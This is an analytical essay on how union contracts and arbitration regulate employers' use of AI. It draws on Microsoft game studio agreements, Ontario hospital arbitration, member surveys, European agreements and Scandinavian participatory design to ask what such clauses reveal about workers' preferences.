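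The method Ontario's arbitrators use also makes new kinds of clauses harder to win. Mathews Dinsdale's *HLDAA Interest Arbitration* (2026), a report from a management-side law firm, lists replication, comparability and demonstrated need among their principles. Arbitrators try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to in free bargaining, look at what similar employers provide, and expect evidence of a problem before changing existing terms. In two awards from March 2026, boards that Johnston also chaired chose wording because it was consistent with other hospitals' contracts. A union that wants the first AI clause of its kind has no such contract to cite. It may also struggle to show a need for notice, because it can't easily document harm from tools it doesn't know about.

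OPSEU lost, but the board's decision may still help it. If a hospital later brings in AI that takes over a technician's work and argues that the old article was written for machines, the union can quote the board's view that the article covers AI. The union can also ask again soon, because the agreement expires on March 31, 2027. The Canadian Union of Public Employees advises its locals to build up protection over several rounds of bargaining because, it says, no single AI clause can provide enough.

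The province's nurses' union would rather have the right to strike than arbitration. After a disappointing award for nursing home staff that same month, ONA (2026) said it was challenging the arbitration statute under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Hollywood's writers showed in 2023 that a strike can win a clause no other employer has accepted, but legislatures choose arbitration for hospitals because a strike can close a ward.

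### The employers' case for flexibility

Many public employers want to wait before agreeing to AI provisions. The president of the St. Paul teachers' union said the school district suggested looking at AI in five years. A union official in British Columbia told Phan Nay, in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (2026), that employers there have been "flat out refusing" to negotiate AI language because the technology is moving too fast. That concern is reasonable, because a rule based on the mistakes of today's AI models could keep the public from benefiting from later models.

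Unlike companies, governments can also argue that they answer to voters, who elect officials to run public services and can remove them if the services are bad. A contract that fixes how an agency may use AI limits what the next administration can change, even if voters elected it to make those changes. Miller and Conti-Cook count it as a strength that Pennsylvania's agreement can outlast Shapiro's term, but a candidate who promised faster benefits decisions through automation could see that as an obstacle. The people waiting for those decisions also took no part in the negotiations. They might prefer an automated approval today to a human one in six weeks, especially if a person still reviewed every denial.

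This is a strong case against clauses that require a person to repeat every routine check, but a weaker one against a duty to give staff advance notice, which doesn't prevent an employer from using any AI system. Sharma doubts that many politicians would admit that an AI project had failed and cancel it, so objections may have more effect before a government commits to one than afterwards.

Some employers ask for complete discretion, not just flexibility. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected the union's proposed AI language and may use AI "in its sole discretion". The union can raise concerns in a joint committee. Harvard is a private employer, but Miami University in Ohio, a public one, agreed to a similar committee for its librarians, though it doesn't claim sole discretion in the quoted passage. Discussing concerns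 in a committee requires almost nothing of the employer and doesn't commit it to any answer.

San José's city government took a position in between. In May 2026, its *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) answered a proposal from three groups of engineers, supervisors and managers by noting that the city's AI policy already prohibits covert biometric identification, emotion analysis, and fully automated decisions made without meaningful oversight that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Those rules protect residents as well as staff. But the city can normally rewrite its own policy, so the protection would be firmer if the contract required the city to keep these prohibitions until the contract expired.

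The Community Colleges of Spokane in Washington State also wanted to wait until AI stopped changing so quickly. The faculty union's president, Jason Eggerman, thought that would never happen. Their contract acknowledges how fast AI is evolving and requires the two sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". When new AI features became available in the colleges' online learning system, staff left them off because the required discussion hadn't taken place. The colleges could still switch them on after talking to the union.

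## Microsoft's game studios: company AI principles written into a union contract

In December 2023, Microsoft agreed to put its published AI principles into a union contract with video game testers. It can't change them there without the union's consent, whereas San José can rewrite the AI policy that protects its staff. Most of the principles are too general for an arbitrator to apply easily. The agreement also requires Microsoft to tell the union about new AI tools and negotiate over their effects, which is more useful.

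### How the testers got an AI clause

The testers work for ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary known for The Elder Scrolls and Fallout, with studios in Maryland and Texas. They look for faults in games, a job called quality assurance (QA). In January 2023, about 300 of them formed Microsoft's first US union (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft just got its first ever labor union in the U.S*). They joined the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the NewsGuild's parent union.

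Microsoft stayed neutral when workers at its game studios sought to unionize. In 2022, while seeking regulators' approval to buy the game company Activision Blizzard, it had promised to make it simpler for workers to choose whether to unionize. The AI terms therefore came from an unusually friendly relationship, at least at the start.

The terms had no force for about 18 months, because a deal on one article normally takes effect only when members ratify the whole contract. Windows Central's *ZeniMax Media quality assurance workers reach tentative contract with Microsoft* (2025) reports that the full contract includes the earlier AI agreement and adds a grievance procedure. Members ratified the contract in June 2025.

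### The principles beside the contract wording

CODE-CWA's union announcement *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Collective Bargaining Yields First-of-its-Kind Tentative Agreement* lists the six principles: AI should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Agrees to Union Contract Terms Governing Its Use of AI* (2023) quotes parts of the contract article, which Bloomberg News had seen.

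| Contract term | Kind of commitment | What the union would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft will apply the six principles "across all of our AI technologies" to help employees in their work | A promise, but with no test for keeping it | That a tool was, for example, unfair or not transparent |
| Technology should "benefit rather than harm workers" | A goal | Probably nothing it could enforce alone, though it could help an arbitrator interpret the other terms |
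| Microsoft will inform the union when AI or other automation "may impact work performed" by members | A duty | That a tool could affect their work and the union wasn't told |
| Microsoft will negotiate over the impact if the union asks | A duty | That the union asked and Microsoft refused or didn't bargain honestly |

Suppose Microsoft used AI to rank testers by the number of bugs they found. Testers assigned to a nearly finished part of a game would get low scores, and the union could cite the principle that AI systems should "treat all people fairly". Microsoft could reply that the tool judged everyone by the same formula. The arbitrator would have to decide what fairness means without an agreed definition. At Politico, the newsroom's Stylebook and correction procedure supplied the kind of detail that this principle lacks.

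The transparency principle might be easier to apply. If managers disciplined a tester for a low score and wouldn't explain what the score measured, an arbitrator could find a breach without settling any difficult question about the software. The union could also ask for any internal rules Microsoft's engineers use to apply the principles, and rely on those.

A later negotiation at Blizzard, another Microsoft subsidiary, may help explain why the company accepted such broad language. Alison Veneto, an editor there, told Grayson (2026), in *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*, that managers resisted guaranteeing benefits they had provided for 20 years because "they don't want to put it in writing". The two sides spent two days negotiating over free game keys and money to spend in Blizzard's games. The comparison is loose because the studios and negotiations were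 different. But a promise of free games has a definite cost, and employees know whether they received them, while a promise that AI will be inclusive commits the company to little unless an arbitrator gives it a definite meaning.

### The AI terms at other Microsoft studios

CWA has since negotiated AI terms for several other groups of Microsoft workers. Most of what is known about these terms comes from the union's summaries.

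| Workers | Contract ratified | AI terms as reported |
|---|---|---|
| ZeniMax testers | June 2025 | Notice when AI "may impact" work; bargaining over the impact on request |
| Blizzard testers in Albany and Austin | January 2026, for three years | AI should support workers, not replace or harm them |
| Nearly 1,900 Blizzard workers, including those testers | September 2026, for four to five years | Human control and review; bargaining over impacts before a material change |
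| More than 260 Activision testers | December 2026, for three years | "Guardrails on unilateral AI implementations" |

The January terms come from TweakTown's *Blizzard QA testers reach agreement with Microsoft, ratify new union contract*, which repeats the union's summary. The December terms come from CWA. PocketGamer.biz's *Blizzard developers ratify first union contract with Microsoft* gives the length of the September contract.

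The September contract is the best documented of the later ones, because Slashdot's *Union Contract with Microsoft Ratified by 1,900 Blizzard Developers and Workers* (2026) reproduces an account of its wording from the games news site Kotaku. The contract acknowledges that AI tools "may be useful" in making games and requires that AI-assisted work remain subject to "appropriate human control and review for accuracy and quality". This could protect testers' jobs as well as quality, since their job is to find errors. But the quoted wording doesn't require the reviewer to be a tester, or even a union member, and it leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

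Blizzard's clause is stronger than ZeniMax's on timing but narrower in coverage. Blizzard has to bargain before it introduces a tool, which the reported ZeniMax wording doesn't require, but only if the tool would "materially" affect union members' work. ZeniMax must give notice of any tool that may affect their work, including automation that isn't AI.

Some accounts make both contracts sound stronger than their reported wording. CWA says Blizzard must "discuss, evaluate, and bargain over the usage" of AI, but Kotaku reports that the company must bargain only over AI's impacts. A right to bargain over usage could let the union argue against having the tool at all. Axios reported in July 2026 that ZeniMax must negotiate before deploying new AI tools and that AI there must support workers, not replace them. The final contract may have improved on the 2023 text, but Axios more likely simplified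 the terms, because Windows Central described the final contract as including the agreement already announced.

### A tool that writes test cases

Suppose ZeniMax introduces an AI tool that writes test cases, the instructions testers follow to check one part of a game. A test case might tell the tester to board a ship, save the game, reload it and check that the character is still on deck. If twenty testers spend a third of their time writing these instructions and the tool can do three-quarters of that work, it frees time equal to five full-time jobs.

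The tool clearly may affect the testers' work, so the studio has to inform the union itself, and an announcement at a team meeting wouldn't be enough. The published accounts of the clause mention no minimum notice period, but Dylan Burton, a tester in the union, said the agreement gave workers the means to address effects before a tool's "potential implementation". Federal law also requires effects bargaining to take place at a meaningful time, so a studio would struggle to defend giving notice after the tool was in daily use. A trial with two testers would be less clear, because the union would call it implementation but the studio might call it research.

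If the union doesn't then ask for negotiations, the studio has no further duty under the clause. CWA's *Identifying and Addressing Workplace AI* (2026), a factsheet for its local unions, advises them to demand information on how the employer uses a tool, what data it collects and how it affects members. The union might learn that the tool also records how long each tester takes to complete a test case. The factsheet also suggests relying on members to report new software, which should work well with testers because their job is to notice changes in software.

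The talks would cover the tool's effects on the testers. The union could ask for training, a limit on how many generated cases each person must check in a day, and a promise not to blame testers for bugs that the tool's cases missed. It could also propose using the saved time for exploratory testing, in which people play freely and look for faults nobody thought to write a test for. The studio would have to consider that proposal, but it could prefer to cut five jobs. CWA uses the term "decisional bargaining" for talks about whether to use the tool at all. The reported ZeniMax wording doesn't give the union a right to those talks, though the union might have an argument under federal law if the tool mainly replaced testers to save on wages.

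If the studio hid the tool or refused to meet, the union could file a grievance and, if that failed, go to arbitration. An arbitrator who found a breach could order the studio to bargain, and might suspend use of the tool in the meantime.

If the two sides honestly try to agree and fail, the studio has still done what the clause requires. No published account mentions a special rule for deadlock. Under ordinary labor law, the studio could generally impose its final offer, and the testers would probably have to wait until the contract expired to strike. The clause therefore gives the testers a chance to change how the studio uses the tool, but they probably couldn't stop the studio from using it.

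At Blizzard, the testers would have somewhat more leverage. The studio couldn't start using the tool until it had bargained, so managers who wanted it for a game due out in three months might offer more to reach a quick deal. But Blizzard would also have more room to argue that a minor tool falls outside the clause. If the tool only suggested titles for test cases, Blizzard could say the effect wasn't material, while ZeniMax would probably still owe notice.

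### No tested dispute, even after the layoffs

Neither the union nor press coverage of these contracts reports a grievance or arbitration over a Microsoft AI clause. CWA's *It’s in Your Contract*, an overview of its AI agreements, describes ZeniMax's as historic, but the only arbitration win it names is the one at Politico. The union would have good reason to publicize a victory over Microsoft, so there has probably been none, though it might not announce a dispute settled privately. The clauses are also new. ZeniMax's has been in force for about 17 months and Blizzard's for three, and Activision testers ratified theirs this week.

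Microsoft's game studios have had several rounds of layoffs since the 2023 agreement. In September 2024, while the ZeniMax terms were still tentative, the company cut 650 gaming jobs two days after hosting an "AI Labor Summit", according to a Slashdot headline. In 2026, it laid off 1,600 employees and planned to lay off 1,600 more, Grayson reported. Workers at studios across the country demonstrated in response.

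The ZeniMax clause wouldn't prevent such layoffs. It applies when AI or other automation may affect union members' work, so a studio that closed a project for lack of money wouldn't owe notice under it. Even if AI were the reason, the reported wording would require only notice and bargaining.

Blizzard's separate layoff terms may be worth more, because employees don't have to prove that AI caused their layoff. Someone laid off after six years would get 60 days' notice, or pay instead, and 12 weeks' severance. CWA also lists four extra weeks regardless of length of service, which would bring the severance to 16 weeks if the two amounts are combined. The CBS journalists' contract, by contrast, provides its extra severance only when AI causes the layoff.

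Laid-off Blizzard employees can also return to suitable open positions for 14 months after their layoff is announced. Paul Cox, who works on World of Warcraft, said in *It is a really good time to be at Blizzard* (Tolbert, 2026) that the union persuaded managers this would help the company too. Blizzard uses internal tools that exist nowhere else, and a new hire needs roughly a year to learn to work independently. This right should help most when Blizzard cuts staff and then grows again. It does much less for a tester replaced by software, because there may be no similar position to return to.

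### An employer that also sells AI

Most employers that have signed AI clauses buy AI tools or build them for their own use. Microsoft also sells AI to other companies, and it wrote its principles before anyone proposed them for a union contract. It calls its products "copilots" to suggest that they work with employees instead of replacing them. A ruling that its AI had harmed its own testers would undermine that message, so the company has some reason to settle disputes early. But it also has a commercial reason to show customers that its own staff use AI widely, which could make managers reluctant to withhold a tool.

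The testers may be able to get more changes made to the software they work with than workers whose employer buys it from a vendor. If a Microsoft tool recorded too much about the testers, the company could redesign it. Microsoft should also be able to explain how its tools work, though it might treat some details as trade secrets.

An arbitrator would be unlikely to read the commitment to apply the principles "across all of our AI technologies" as covering the products Microsoft sells. The sentence goes on to describe helping employees in their work, and a union contract ordinarily governs the jobs in the bargaining unit. The testers could object if ZeniMax used a Microsoft tool to score their performance, but they would have no grievance if Microsoft sold the same tool to another game company. That company's testers would have to rely on their own contract, if they had one.

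In the week of the ZeniMax deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, to discuss how to include workers' views in developing AI. This comes closer to giving workers influence over Microsoft's products than anything in the game studios' contracts. But CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI* describes the partnership as an "open dialogue" and doesn't mention any way to take a disagreement about a product to an arbitrator.

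## What the contracts restrict, and what that shows about what workers want

Microsoft's testers can bargain over how an AI tool affects their jobs, but their contract doesn't set a standard for how well the tool must work. The other agreements also mostly restrict what an employer does with AI and contain few requirements for the AI itself.

The table compares the main agreements. Most set no penalty in advance, so the last column often lists what an arbitrator could order or what limits the remedy.

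| Agreement | AI use restricted | Form of the rule | Who must comply | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Lower pay or credit because of AI text; undisclosed AI text; forced use; sale of scripts for training | Price (full fees for work on AI drafts); disclosure; ban on forced use; notice of training licenses | Studios; writers also need consent to use AI | No set penalty; unpaid fees are the easiest loss to prove |
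| Film and television actors | Copying an actor; using synthetic performers in human roles | Consent and price; notice, bargaining and a test of added value | Studios | Money only |
| Performers in commercials | Copying a performer; synthetic performers; training on performances | Consent and price; fee to benefit plans; no training without the union's consent | Advertisers and their agencies | For replacing people to save money, what a human would have earned |
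| Video game performers | Copying a voice; live generated speech | Consent, price and reports on use | Game companies | Money only |
| Politico journalists | AI newsgathering without oversight; new tools that change jobs | Human review; notice and bargaining | Politico, including its engineers | Withdrawal of both tools, negotiated after a ruling |
| Other newsrooms | Layoffs because of AI; AI stories under a reporter's name | Ban or extra severance; right to withhold a byline | Publishers and broadcasters | Extra severance at CBS; elsewhere, up to an arbitrator |
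| Kaiser Permanente staff | New AI for monitoring; AI recommendations without human evaluation | Notice; human review "as appropriate"; joint committee | Kaiser | Local contracts only for monitoring; committee's advice isn't binding |
| Pennsylvania state employees | Unreviewed generative AI output | Human review; joint committee | State agencies | None given in published accounts |
| School and university staff | Courses without a human teacher; AI layoffs; discipline based solely on AI | Bans; joint committees; the employee's own judgment at Michigan | Schools and universities | Order to comply or to reinstate staff |
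| Microsoft game workers | New tools that affect their work; unreviewed AI-assisted work at Blizzard | Notice and bargaining; human review; general principles | Microsoft's studios | Order to bargain |

### The uses that recur

Workers' most common concern is being replaced. The screenwriters' fee rule, the payments for synthetic performers, the newsroom layoff clauses and the City University of New York's requirement that a person teach every course all make it harder or more expensive to do without staff. An employer can get around most of these rules fairly easily by leaving a vacancy unfilled, blaming a budget deficit or paying the required amount.

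The rules on copying a person are firmer, because they usually require that person's consent. Even The New York Times and ProPublica, which resisted other AI terms, offered limits on replicas. But a promise not to copy reporters would cost a newspaper far less than a promise never to replace them, so the firmer rules don't show that workers mind being copied more than losing their jobs.

Nearly every agreement includes some duty to tell workers or their union about AI. Giving notice is a small burden for employers, and unions can't use their other rights without it. Requirements for human review are common where mistakes reach the public, as in newsrooms and benefits offices.

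The screenwriters' contract protects them from being forced to use AI, but few other workers have similar protection. The closest equivalent is the Michigan library staff's right to decide when AI should assist them. Limits on using workers' output to train AI mostly cover people whose past work an AI developer might pay for. Nurses' notes and testers' bug reports could also be used to train a model, but the reported terms for those workers don't mention training.

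### Few rules about the AI itself

As far as their published terms show, none of these agreements sets a maximum error rate, specifies a test for bias, or lists what a system may do on its own. Pennsylvania's side letter comes closest, since it reportedly requires monitoring for biased effects.

Some European agreements go further. A 2020 agreement at IBM in Germany classifies AI tools by their potential harm to workers, from none to high, and by their transparency, and it created an ethics board to oversee compliance (Kahancová, *Collective Bargaining Practices on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management*, 2024). In 2019, the delivery company Hermes agreed with a British union to change its automated payment system so that drivers would get at least the minimum wage (Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European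 Services Sectors*). Drivers can check this against their pay slips without knowing how the software works. In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr accepts responsibility for its algorithms' decisions and must explain and justify them (Eurofound, *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work*, 2025).

Rules like IBM's are hard to write and harder to enforce. To prove that a model makes too many mistakes, a union needs test data, access to the system, and agreement on what counts as a mistake.

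Workers also have mixed interests in accuracy. A nurse would like a monitoring system that raises fewer false alarms, but a system that never errs would strengthen a hospital's argument for employing fewer nurses. Human review addresses both concerns because the reviewer catches errors and keeps a job. The lack of accuracy limits in the contracts is therefore poor evidence that workers don't care about accuracy.

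### What union members report about their own contracts

The agreements in the table are a small group that attracted attention. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) provides evidence on ordinary workplaces from a survey of 1,634 union members, conducted through the polling firm YouGov in January and February 2025. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization concerned with economic inequality, published the results.

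The survey asked whether a member's contract required the employer to do any of six things about electronic monitoring and automated tracking:

- notify workers before introducing a tool
- explain how it will use the data
- limit what data it collects
- give workers access to the data
- let workers correct the data
- let workers dispute decisions based on the data

Members could also answer that they didn't know. In two more questions, they rated how strongly they agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs and that they had meaningful input into the use of technology at work.

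About 38% of members reported at least one of the six terms, 42% didn't know, and 20% reported none. Notice was the most common term, at 23%, while only 12% reported a right to correct data. About 18% reported three or more terms. The true share with some protection could be well above 38%, because many of those who didn't know may have had a clause they had never read. It could also be lower if members assumed their contracts covered more than they did.

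Members who reported a term also felt better informed. On a five-point scale, they scored 0.76 points higher on understanding and 1.03 points higher on input than other members. These differences fell to 0.55 and 0.75 when Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for demographics, sector and union. The clauses may not have caused the differences. People who follow union business closely are more likely to know what their contract contains and to feel informed about technology. A company whose managers listen to staff might also be more willing to sign such a clause.

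The survey may be a better measure of whether workers feel consulted than of whether their contracts protect them. Members whose contracts required notice reported more input, but there was no such link for limits on data collection. Notice tells workers something even if the employer doesn't change its plans, while a limit protects workers even if they have never heard of it.

Unions were bargaining over workplace surveillance long before generative AI, so the survey is probably measuring that older concern as well as newer ones about AI. Among members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51.5% reported a term on monitoring, compared with 36% for contracts from 2024 or 2025. The older group had only 158 respondents, though, and some may have misremembered.

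Contract terms don't match exposure to these tools well by industry. Retail workers, for instance, report above-average monitoring but few contract terms that limit it. They match better by race, since Black and Hispanic workers report both more monitoring and more contract terms than white workers.

Teachers' unions had some of the lowest rates, at 18% for the NEA and 21% for the AFT, although education contracts contain some of the clearest AI rules. The survey's six options didn't include a requirement that a person teach every course, and they also left out replicas, AI-written text and layoffs.

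All the answers are members' beliefs about their contracts at one point in time. Members also reported what their contracts contained rather than what they wanted in them. A shop steward who had fought for a limit on cameras and lost would have given the same answer as one who had never thought to ask for one.

### Two collections of contract terms

Collections of contract texts don't rely on anyone's memory. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge 2025), an inventory from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, presents technology provisions from more than 175 of the over 500 US agreements reviewed. That share, about a third, isn't an estimate of how many union contracts regulate technology, because the 500 aren't a random sample and the inventory includes older clauses that unions can still use against new tools.

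Kresge told Malone, in *automation meets arbitration*, a technology newsletter, that provisions now often focus on process, such as notice, access to information and a formal role in discussions. Others apply after a tool is introduced. Some protect employees from blame for a system's errors, and some prevent employers from turning productivity gains into heavier workloads. The better-known contracts largely lack this workload protection, which matters because a tool can make every job worse without eliminating any.

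WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labor data, has a much larger database, with over 3,000 agreements from 75 countries, according to its *Identifying Collective Bargaining Practices on AI in the European services sectors*. Few deal with AI in any detail. Brunnerová and colleagues analyzed 30 European agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management, the use of software to do a manager's work. Half came from Spain and eight from Germany.

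| Topic | Agreements that mention it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Training in AI tools | 22 |
| A role for workers or unions when technology is new | 18 |
| Working time and the right to disconnect | 14 |
| Compliance with privacy law | 12 |
| Monitoring | 3 |
| AI in hiring, organizing work or assessing workers | 1 |

These European agreements are quite different from the American ones. They cover the right to ignore work messages after hours, which barely features in the US cases, but not consent to digital replicas, which is central to the actors' contracts. This is partly because the sample includes nine manufacturing agreements and only one from publishing and media.

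Job losses are a concern in Europe too. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working life, cites a study of French company agreements from 2017 to 2024. Of those that address AI, 34.7% also mention employment, compared with 3.9% of all company agreements. Agreements in finance and insurance focus on AI replacing workers, while those in information and communications focus more on training.

### From a clause to a preference

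A clause has an advantage over an opinion poll because the union usually had to give something up to get it. *Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 Canadian contracts signed between 1986 and 2015 to estimate the value of contractual rights. A one-standard-deviation increase in workers' rights was worth about 5.7% of wages, or $3,420 a year for someone earning $60,000. The estimate isn't specific to technology, but it supports the idea that workers value contract language as well as pay.

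The same study shows why counting clauses is a poor way to measure how much workers want them. Contracts gave workers more rights when income taxes rose, because a right is untaxed and a raise isn't. They also gave workers more rights when workers had better job prospects elsewhere. Workers' wishes needn't have changed in either case, since higher taxes made rights cheaper compared with wages and better job prospects made the union stronger. Nurses at two hospitals could want the same limits on AI but get different contracts because one hospital was short of staff.

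Research on AI bargaining also finds that leverage matters. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) compared cases on several continents and found that talks were more effective where employers faced limits on leaving the relationship and where workers had support for a collective voice.

Opening demands help separate what a union wanted from what it could get. The screenwriters asked for a ban on AI writing and got a definition of authorship. The Kaiser unions wanted involvement at "inception" but got a task force that can only advise. Ontario's hospital union asked for notice and was turned down. In all three cases, the final text understates what the union wanted, though the demands may overstate it, because negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get.

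When a clause's wording came from the employer, as it did with Microsoft's AI principles and much of the screenwriters' article, the clause mainly shows what the employer could accept. It can't be read as even the minimum that workers want.

Brunnerová and colleagues also surveyed unions in 2023 about the gap between what they wanted and what they had won. The survey reached 148 trade unionists in 32 countries, and 90 responses covered the questions about bargaining topics. Sixty-eight percent wanted to bargain over a right to challenge automated decisions but weren't yet doing so, and 59 percent said the same about automated checks of job applicants' social media. Yet hiring and assessment appeared in only one of the 30 agreements, while training appeared in 22. Training is probably much easier to win because employers also benefit when staff know how to use a new tool.

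This survey has the opposite weakness to a contract, because respondents could ask for everything without giving anything up. Half were national union officers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary workers. UNI Europa, the federation of service unions whose affiliates took part, helped prepare the study and wants more bargaining over AI.

### Why a clause may be missing

The same survey asked unions why their agreements had no AI terms. The researchers grouped the most common answers, which show that agreements can lack these terms for many different reasons.

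| Reason for having no AI terms | Answers | What the missing clause suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI had only just begun | 17 | It may come later |
| Not necessary yet, or other priorities | 12 | AI wasn't a pressing concern |
| The employer refused to discuss it | 7 | The union tried and failed |
| Too little information about AI | 5 | The union didn't know what to ask for |
| Too little power, money or legal support | 5 | The union had weak leverage |
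| Broader rules already reduced the threat | 4 | Workers had protection elsewhere |
| The company wasn't open about its AI use | 3 | The union couldn't see the problem |

Only 12 of these 53 answers suggest that the union saw no need for a clause yet. Some of those unions may have cared about AI but cared more about pay.

The law can make a clause unnecessary or very hard to get. Spanish law already entitles workers' representatives to information about algorithms that affect working conditions, so a union there has less reason to bargain for it. In the US, the choice of an AI system may be only a permissive subject of bargaining. This helps explain why American clauses so often deal with a tool's effects, even though workers might care just as much about whether the employer buys it.

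Older clauses may also cover AI without mentioning it, such as Kaiser's employment security agreement and the American Postal Workers Union's no-layoff clause. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024) recounts how the postal clause protected workers when the postal service introduced sorting machines and barcode readers. Anyone searching such a contract for "artificial intelligence" would find nothing and could wrongly conclude that the workers had no protection from it.

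Workers often learn of a right only when someone files a grievance or goes to court over it, according to *Do Words Matter?* (2024), an earlier draft of the Canadian study by Arold, Ash and colleagues. Members can't easily ask their union to improve a clause they have never heard of, and 42% of the American members surveyed didn't know whether they had one on monitoring.

### Borrowed wording

Unions often start from language that someone else wrote. The public employees' union AFSCME offers its negotiators sample wording for every item on its *Checklist of Contract Clauses*. Public Services International, a global union federation, runs an online collection of clauses that unions can adapt in bargaining, according to DAIR Institute's *Contract Language*. At a June 2026 conference, a workshop listed by Labor Notes (2026) taught participants to draft demands using examples from the Berkeley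 inventory.

Borrowing contract language is sensible for a small local union with no lawyer, and members may choose a template because it describes their problem well. But ten contracts that share a borrowed sentence are weaker evidence of what workers want than ten contracts written independently.

Shared wording may also explain part of the growth in newsroom clauses. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild counted more than three dozen agreements with AI language by May 2025. The union has since counted 85 to 90 such agreements. Journalists may have become more worried about AI, but their negotiators also had more wording to copy and could cite a ruling after the Politico case.

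In Spain, unions and employers' associations included AI in their national framework agreement. Birte Dedden of UNI Europa said in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) that the framework requires all new agreements to include terms on AI or digitalization. According to Eurofound, the national organizations only called for bargaining over AI and recommended how to negotiate clauses. Official figures fit Eurofound's description better, since in 2023 only 110 of 1,773 Spanish agreements regulated the introduction of new technology.

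Wording has spread from national agreements to company agreements. Spain's national insurance agreement calls for human oversight and transparency, and Olmedo Jiménez (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in Spanish collective bargaining agreements*, found identical or similar provisions in company agreements. Such a company clause may show what national negotiators thought important, but the company's own staff might never have discussed it.

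Dedden contrasts such general commitments with recent Italian agreements, which name particular tools, such as chatbots in call centers, and set rules for each. These specific rules are better evidence of what local workers want, because a union is unlikely to copy a rule about call-center chatbots unless its members work with them.

### Whose wishes count

A contract covers a whole bargaining unit, and its members may disagree about AI. A well-known voice actor might want to license a digital replica, while one who plays minor characters would prefer a ban on them. At McClatchy, some reporters withheld their bylines from AI-assisted stories and others signed them. Jeremy Schwartz, an economist at Loyola University Maryland, made a similar point to Malone about differences between occupations. Teachers may welcome help with lesson plans, whereas dockworkers have spent years fighting automation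 and tend to see new systems as a threat to their jobs.

How well a clause reflects members' views depends partly on whether the union asked them. Among American members who answered questions about their last contract negotiation, 70% told Hertel-Fernandez that their union had surveyed members, and 41% that it had invited them to bargaining sessions. Members of unions that had invited them were about seven percentage points more likely to report a contract term on monitoring. The difference was about the same for unions that had prepared to strike. Open sessions may bring up concerns that officials would otherwise miss, but they may simply leave members better informed about the final contract.

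The public can want something different again. When railroads switched from steam to diesel, a strong union kept firemen on the crew, though there was no longer a fire to tend. That protected their jobs but raised the cost of running a train. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors faster adoption of technology, similarly objects to union limits on AI. In a statement that Malone quotes, he argues that the limits will slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should instead push for better programs for displaced workers.

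Atkinson's argument applies best to rules that make employers keep paying for work nobody needs. It is less convincing for a rule requiring an editor to read AI-written news before publication, because readers benefit from that too. But that rule reflects readers' interests only as journalists see them. Some readers might accept more mistakes in return for coverage of a town council that no reporter attends.

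### What the clauses still reveal

Despite these problems, some clauses are strong evidence of what workers want. The best evidence comes from clauses that the union proposed, the employer resisted and members made sacrifices to win, because members are unlikely to give up work for terms they don't care about. Video game performers, for example, stayed on strike for almost 11 months, mainly over AI, and won rules on consent and pay for replicas.

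Similar rules in unrelated workplaces are also evidence of what workers want. Spain's national banking agreement gives workers a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated systems, with exceptions set by law. Pennsylvania's side letter and many newsroom contracts also keep a person involved. The employers, laws and AI tools are quite different, so a shared template is unlikely to explain the similarity. But the American cases are less independent than they look. SAG-AFTRA negotiated three of the ten entries in the first table, and the Communications Workers of America, including its NewsGuild, had a part in three more.

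The contracts are much weaker evidence of which uses of AI workers object to most. Members vote on a whole package, so a yes vote doesn't show whether they would have given up a replica clause for a bigger raise. The strength of a rule also depends on what it costs the employer. Monitoring is a minor subject in the best-known contracts, yet 69% of American workers in Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey reported some form of monitoring at work. Asking members how much pay they would give up for each kind of clause would be a more direct test, but neither the American nor the European survey included such questions.

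The contracts also don't show that workers accept the uses left unrestricted. A tester whose contract sets no accuracy standard hasn't agreed to work with an unreliable tool, and an actor who voted for the 2026 contract may still want a complete ban on synthetic performers.

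## Whether bargaining can serve as a way to write rules for AI systems

Union contracts are an imperfect record of what workers want, but bargaining could still be a good way to write rules. It would be a form of participatory specification, in which the people affected by an AI system help set the rules for how it may behave or be used. Scandinavian unions tried something similar with workplace computers in the 1970s. Since 2023, two AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave.

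### Scandinavian unions and workplace computers

In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the computer systems that employers were installing in its members' factories. The project helped lead to "data agreements", which gave workers information about new systems and a say in how employers introduced them. Norway's main union and employer federations signed a national agreement of this kind in 1975. So bargaining over technology was, almost from the start, part of the approach that researchers later called participatory design.

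More projects followed in the late 1970s, as computers began to take over skilled work. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), workers had to teach researchers how they did their jobs, and researchers had to teach workers what computers could do. The projects aimed to treat a computer as a tool under a skilled worker's control.

A data agreement was of limited use if every system on the market was designed for employers who wanted less skilled staff. So in the Utopia project of 1981 to 1985, researchers and Nordic graphic workers designed their own tools for laying out newspaper pages. They tried out ideas on simple mock-ups so that typesetters could find flaws before anyone wrote the software.

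Elmqvist and colleagues, who want to revive the approach for AI, credit workers' influence with reducing resistance to new technology. They don't expect it to reach the training of the largest AI models, because that costs too much for any community-based process. They see more opportunity for it in the systems that organizations build on top of those models, which are also the systems most union clauses cover. They also cite research showing that most participatory AI projects begin after developers have made the main design decisions. Kaiser's unions asked for involvement at "inception" to avoid that problem.

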